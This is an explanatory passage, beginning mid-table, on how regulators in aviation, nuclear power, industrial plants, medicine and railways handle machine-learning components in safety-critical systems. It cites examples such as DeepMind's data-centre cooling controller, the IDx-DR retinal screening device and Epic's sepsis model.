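| Water, gas, heating and electricity supply; road traffic control | The AI Act itself | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices | The AI Act itself | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | The Machinery Regulation, which the European Commission must extend | By 2 August 2028 |
| Aircraft, cars and trains | Each sector's own rules, which must take the AI Act into account | As the Commission adopts new rules |

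The requirements for the first group were originally due to apply from August 2026, and those for products from August 2027. Lawmakers postponed them mainly because the technical standards were late. They also moved machinery out of the group that the AI Act covers directly, because manufacturers might otherwise have had to satisfy two overlapping laws.

For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires risk management, suitable training data, documentation, logs, human oversight, and an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. It sets no failure rate, so manufacturers still have to derive one. High-risk systems do not always need an independent assessment, because manufacturers may still rely on recognised standards instead where a product law allows it.

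Products already on the market are exempt from the new requirements until their design changes significantly. If a manufacturer has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units. The exemption is reasonable for a boiler valve, but a learned component may need retraining to correct a fault. If retraining counts as a significant change, the manufacturer can keep the exemption only by leaving the fault in place.

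The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, contains some rules for learning systems. It requires an independent assessment of safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, and machines with evolving behaviour must stay within their defined task and movement space. A conventional guard works well for the second rule, because a simple position sensor can detect when a robot arm leaves its permitted area. It is less clear whether the wording covers a network that stops learning before the machine is sold.

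### Aviation

EASA classifies AI by how much work it leaves to people. A Level 0 system analyses information in the background. A Level 1 system helps a person who makes the decisions. A Level 2 system acts automatically under human oversight, and a Level 3 system operates with little or no human intervention.

In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed AI rules for aviation in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes the rules as a response to the AI Act and expects them to maintain the current level of safety. They set general requirements for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, quotes EASA on two deliberate limits. AI systems may at first perform only functions up to a certain level of criticality, and safety-related systems may not keep learning in service. Developers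 have to retrain them on the ground and introduce each new version through a controlled, documented process.

Both limits make sense because rare failures are hard to test for. The limit on criticality keeps learned components away from functions whose failure rates nobody could demonstrate. The ban on learning in service keeps the test evidence relevant.

EASA's proposed rules on AI are not yet in force. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments by September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

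EASA has begun to consider more autonomous systems. In June 2026, it released a draft of the third issue of its concept paper for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft adds Level 3, in which the human user may be remote or absent, and covers reinforcement learning. According to an unsigned blog post, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), under the draft EASA could reduce the required development rigour by one level if an AI system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, but never where a failure would be catastrophic.

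Accepting weaker evidence for a system because it improves safety has some merit, since refusing an imperfect system can also lead to deaths. But the benefit must be demonstrated first, and airline accidents are so rare that a comparison like the one for driverless taxis would take far longer. The approach seems better suited to small aircraft, which crash more often.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers and that "black box" systems, whose reasoning nobody can follow, are unsuitable for aircraft and air traffic control. Taken literally, the objection to black boxes would exclude most neural networks, whatever their purpose. It is a strong argument against giving a network authority over the aircraft, but a weaker one against a network that points out other traffic to a pilot who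 is also watching for it. Keeping the decision with the pilot also helps little when there are only seconds to act.

Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve Level 2 systems, or Level 3 systems that a human can override, before 2035. Systems that nobody can override would follow in 2050. Mitchell may be citing an older timetable. If his dates are current, EASA is writing rules for Level 2 about a decade before it expects to use them.

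Regulators can also approve individual projects before general rules exist. A special condition adds requirements for a feature that existing rules did not foresee. The UK CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, uses one to address the trustworthiness of systems based on machine learning, explaining that the usual specifications for small aeroplanes are inadequate for them.

The US FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which continue to change. The agency plans to start with less critical uses and build on experience. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, the FAA and EASA are still developing their guidance and want to adapt existing safety principles instead of replacing them.

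AI already supports many airline operations, but it does not fly airliners. The cockpit system that Ryan describes from an EASA conference in September 2026 was a demonstration. It organises information and compares options for the crew, and its developer stresses that the pilot decides. Aviation regulators have for decades allowed airliners to land themselves in fog using conventional systems, but they do not yet have an accepted way to assure a learned component for the same job.

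### Nuclear power

Nuclear regulators have come closest to addressing both how much failure a use of AI can tolerate and how well the AI can be checked. The Canadian, British and American regulators' *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024) sorts uses by how serious a failure would be and how independently the AI acts.

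| | AI informs or assists a person | AI acts with little or no supervision |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure could significantly affect safety** | *Helping to design or maintain safety systems.* Verify outputs thoroughly before anyone acts on them. | *Optimising control and protection.* The AI must work properly, or a more robust system must contain its failures. |
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety** | Greatest flexibility. | Maintain the model and control changes, because people have less time to intervene. |

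The regulators distinguish the two upper cells by time. People may in principle be able to verify what an autonomous system does, but not before it acts. This is sensible, although it treats verification mainly as a human job. An automatic checker can test a power dispatch in a fraction of a second, so an autonomous system can sometimes be easier to check than one that advises a busy engineer. The regulators allow for this by letting more robust components contain the AI's failures.

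Their best example starts in the lower half of the table. A plant uses AI to analyse its turbine's maintenance records and decide which jobs it can skip. The turbine isn't part of the reactor's protection, but if it then stops unexpectedly more often, the reactor also shuts down more often, and each shutdown places a demand on the safety systems. An operator who classified the tool by its immediate output would miss this risk.

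The regulators advise using the simplest suitable technology and accept that AI is sometimes the wrong choice. They also warn that if several reactors use the same AI system, one fault could affect them all. For some uses, they think a failure would have such severe consequences that AI would be very hard to justify until verification methods improve.

The regulators are more positive about AI that removes people from danger. For example, technicians handle radioactive material through gloves fixed in the wall of a sealed box. A machine could do this work instead, and the risk that it damages the box may be negligible compared with the radiation dose the technicians would avoid. The regulators still want designers to plan how to recover from a failure.

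The paper is neither a requirement nor official guidance, and if one of the three regulators accepts a use of AI, the others do not have to. Where no standard covers a kind of system, such as AI that advises control room staff, the regulators would expect an operator to compare it with existing standards for control rooms and software, then find other ways to deal with the gaps.

Known deployments are much more modest than AI control of a reactor. In November 2024, Pacific Gas and Electric announced that it would install Atomic Canyon's generative AI system at its Diablo Canyon plant in California to help staff search technical documents. Staff can spot a wrong answer fairly easily by checking the document. Omissions are harder to notice, because a search that misses the latest version of a procedure may look complete. For work on safety systems, staff would therefore still need a controlled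 list of current procedures.

### Industrial plants

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies issued advice for companies that run power stations, waterworks, factories and similar plants. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers safety as well as security, and following it is voluntary. "Operational technology" means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies use a common model of such systems to show where companies use AI or could use it:

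| Level | Equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers, such as PLCs | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Control room systems for one process | Detecting early signs of faults and alerting operators |
| 3 | Systems for the whole site | Predicting maintenance needs, recommending actions |
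| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents that improve workflows or analyse exported data |

Plants typically use conventional predictive models at the lower levels of their systems and language models on their business networks, far from the machines. The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants, because it may be unreliable and can invent plausible false information. They want people to remain responsible for safety and advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved.

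The agencies also recommend ways to keep a plant running when the AI fails. Companies should set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, and plan how to bypass or replace the AI. Staff should practise checking the AI's output against other sensors or what they can see and hear. The agencies recommend that AI changes to a controller's program be subject to safety limits or other points at which a person can step in. The experiments with language models showed that a person may not find every mistake by reading the code, so a plant should also check the program's safety properties automatically.

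The agencies' table lists maintaining a safe state as a possible job for a small model in a local controller. But if the safe state depends on that model, the model is performing a safety function, and a company should treat it as one. The agencies also suggest that companies with more experience can move from fixed safety limits to anomaly detection. This may find complicated faults earlier, but anomaly detectors miss some dangers and raise false alarms, so the fixed limits should stay in place beneath them.

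The agencies' worked example has a similar gap. A fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, reduce downtime by 25 percent and cut maintenance costs by 15 percent. The only risk the example lists from wrong predictions is replacing equipment too early. The AI could also miss a failure, which matters more if the savings come from fewer inspections.

### Cooling and distillation

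Google's data centres are probably the best-known case of a learned component controlling industrial equipment directly. In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind reported that following a learned system's recommendations had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 percent. Operators found the recommendations laborious to carry out by hand, so in 2018 the companies let the system adjust the equipment itself.

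Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors and uses neural networks to predict how different settings would affect energy use. It chooses the settings that should use the least energy within a set of safety limits. The data centre's own control system then checks these settings against limits set by the operators before applying them. The AI rejects actions it is too uncertain about, and if it breaks a limit or the connection fails, conventional control gradually takes over. Operators can also switch the AI off at any time.

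DeepMind reported average savings of about 12 percent at first and about 30 percent after nine months, and said the system was running in several data centres. It had chosen to give up some savings by limiting the system to a narrow range of settings. These are the companies' own figures, and savings measured against an older way of running the same equipment may not carry over to other buildings. In 2022 Jerry Luo and colleagues at DeepMind and the building equipment company Trane reported savings of about 9 and 13 percent from live tests at two commercial sites. Phaidra, a company founded by former DeepMind staff, sells similar control systems.

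A chemical plant is a harder test, because leaving the permitted range can be more dangerous. For 35 days in early 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let a reinforcement learning system control a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. Workers had previously adjusted its valves by hand, because conventional automatic control had failed to keep the product quality and liquid levels right while making good use of waste heat.

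Yokogawa trained the controller in a simulator, and the companies checked its behaviour before letting it run the real column. ENEOS Materials, which had taken over the plant, adopted the system for regular use in March 2023, after about a year of operation. The companies reported 40 percent less steam use than under manual control. The record is encouraging but covers one column and one year, too little to estimate how often the controller would make a dangerous mistake.

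Both applications suit a learned component because temperatures and levels change over minutes, ordinary sensors measure them, and engineers can write down the limits in advance. The controller can then optimize for savings within that safe range. Neither application's record supports using such a controller without the limits.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised. The list held 1,247 devices in July 2025, 956 of them in radiology, and passed 1,300 by the end of that year. This is far more than in any other safety-critical sector, partly because most of these devices help a doctor who also sees the patient or the image.

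The number of authorised devices is weak evidence of how well they work. Most reach the market through a procedure in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a new clinical trial. In 2025 Branden Lee and colleagues examined the recalls of 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised. Sixty devices (6 percent) had been recalled, some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. The most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

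The share of early recalls is probably too high, because many of the devices were new and had not been on sale long enough for a late recall. A recall may also concern an ordinary part of the device rather than its learned component, and it does not mean that a patient was harmed. A poor device may never be recalled if few hospitals use it. Still, the link between recalls and missing validation gives hospitals a reason to ask for clinical results before they buy.

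Some devices work without a doctor. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and decides whether to refer the patient to a specialist. In the trial that supported the authorisation, which enrolled 900 patients, it detected 87 percent of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91 percent of the others. Missing about one in eight of the patients with the disease would be unacceptable for a device that had to recognise a heart attack, but retinal damage usually develops slowly, patients should come back for regular tests, and many would otherwise not have been examined.

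The FDA handles updates differently from the way EASA proposes to. A manufacturer can submit a plan describing the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what effects they may have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Manufacturers then have one less reason to leave a known fault uncorrected, but safety depends heavily on whether the planned tests can detect new faults introduced by retraining.

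The list also omits some software that affects patients. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model came from Epic, a supplier of hospital records systems, and the FDA had not reviewed it. Among about 38,000 hospital stays, it missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18 percent of all patients. Following up every alert would have taken doctors a great deal of time. Epic has since revised the model.

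### Railways

Railway signalling allows very little use of AI. EN 50128, for years the main European standard for signalling software, listed "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended at safety integrity levels 1 to 4. The entry covered programs that use AI to respond to their own faults, and developers had to justify using one. EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 in 2023.

Railway signalling has little need for machine learning. Simple equipment can detect whether a section of track is occupied, and a signal can turn red when that equipment fails. Some metros have run without drivers since the 1980s using conventional automation. Their tracks run in tunnels, on viaducts or behind fences, and many stations have platform doors, so the trains have few obstacles to detect. The mining company Rio Tinto runs driverless ore trains on about 1,700 kilometres of track in a remote part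 of Western Australia.

People and vehicles can be on the track at level crossings, so a driverless regional train that uses them needs an obstacle detector. Signalling standards don't cover how to assure a learned detector, so a railway would have to build most of that safety argument itself. A learned component that only chooses an economical speed is much easier to put into service, because the signalling limits the effect of its errors.

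### Where the pattern holds and where it fails

Most of these uses follow from how much error they tolerate and whether anything can catch an error in time.

| Use | Tolerance for error | Can anything catch an error in time? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre cooling, distillation | High within fixed limits | Yes, ordinary sensors and limits | In service |
| Searching nuclear documents | High if staff read the original | Usually, though omissions are hard to spot | In service |
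| Screening for retinal damage | Moderate, because the disease is slow | Partly, at the next test | In service |
| Airline flight control | Very low | Seldom | Not in service |
| Obstacle detection for trains on open track | Low | No | In development |
| Sepsis warnings | Low if doctors rely on them | Only if doctors examine patients anyway | In service, without FDA review in 2021 |
| Driverless taxis | Low | No | In service in some cities |

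A reactor's protection system has criteria that anyone can check, so simple rules can do the job. In aircraft collision avoidance, engineers can compare a neural network's advice with the table it replaces, but an aircraft that carried the whole table for this purpose would not need the network. A checkable task is therefore a good candidate for a learned component only when finding the answer is much harder than checking it, or when the component does something useful beyond safety, such as saving energy.

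The sepsis model shows the opposite problem. Its errors could harm patients, but hospitals could adopt it without an FDA review because of how US rules classify software that supports medical decisions. Regulators can apply the two questions only to the products they review.

Driverless taxis are the clearest exception, largely because of the law. US carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which don't test how well software drives. States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads, and the cars are mainly compared with human drivers, who are much less safe than airliners or reactors. Authorities therefore rely heavily on reports from cars already in service and can restrict a company when those reports show a problem, whereas an aviation regulator would expect the manufacturer to find such a problem before carrying passengers.
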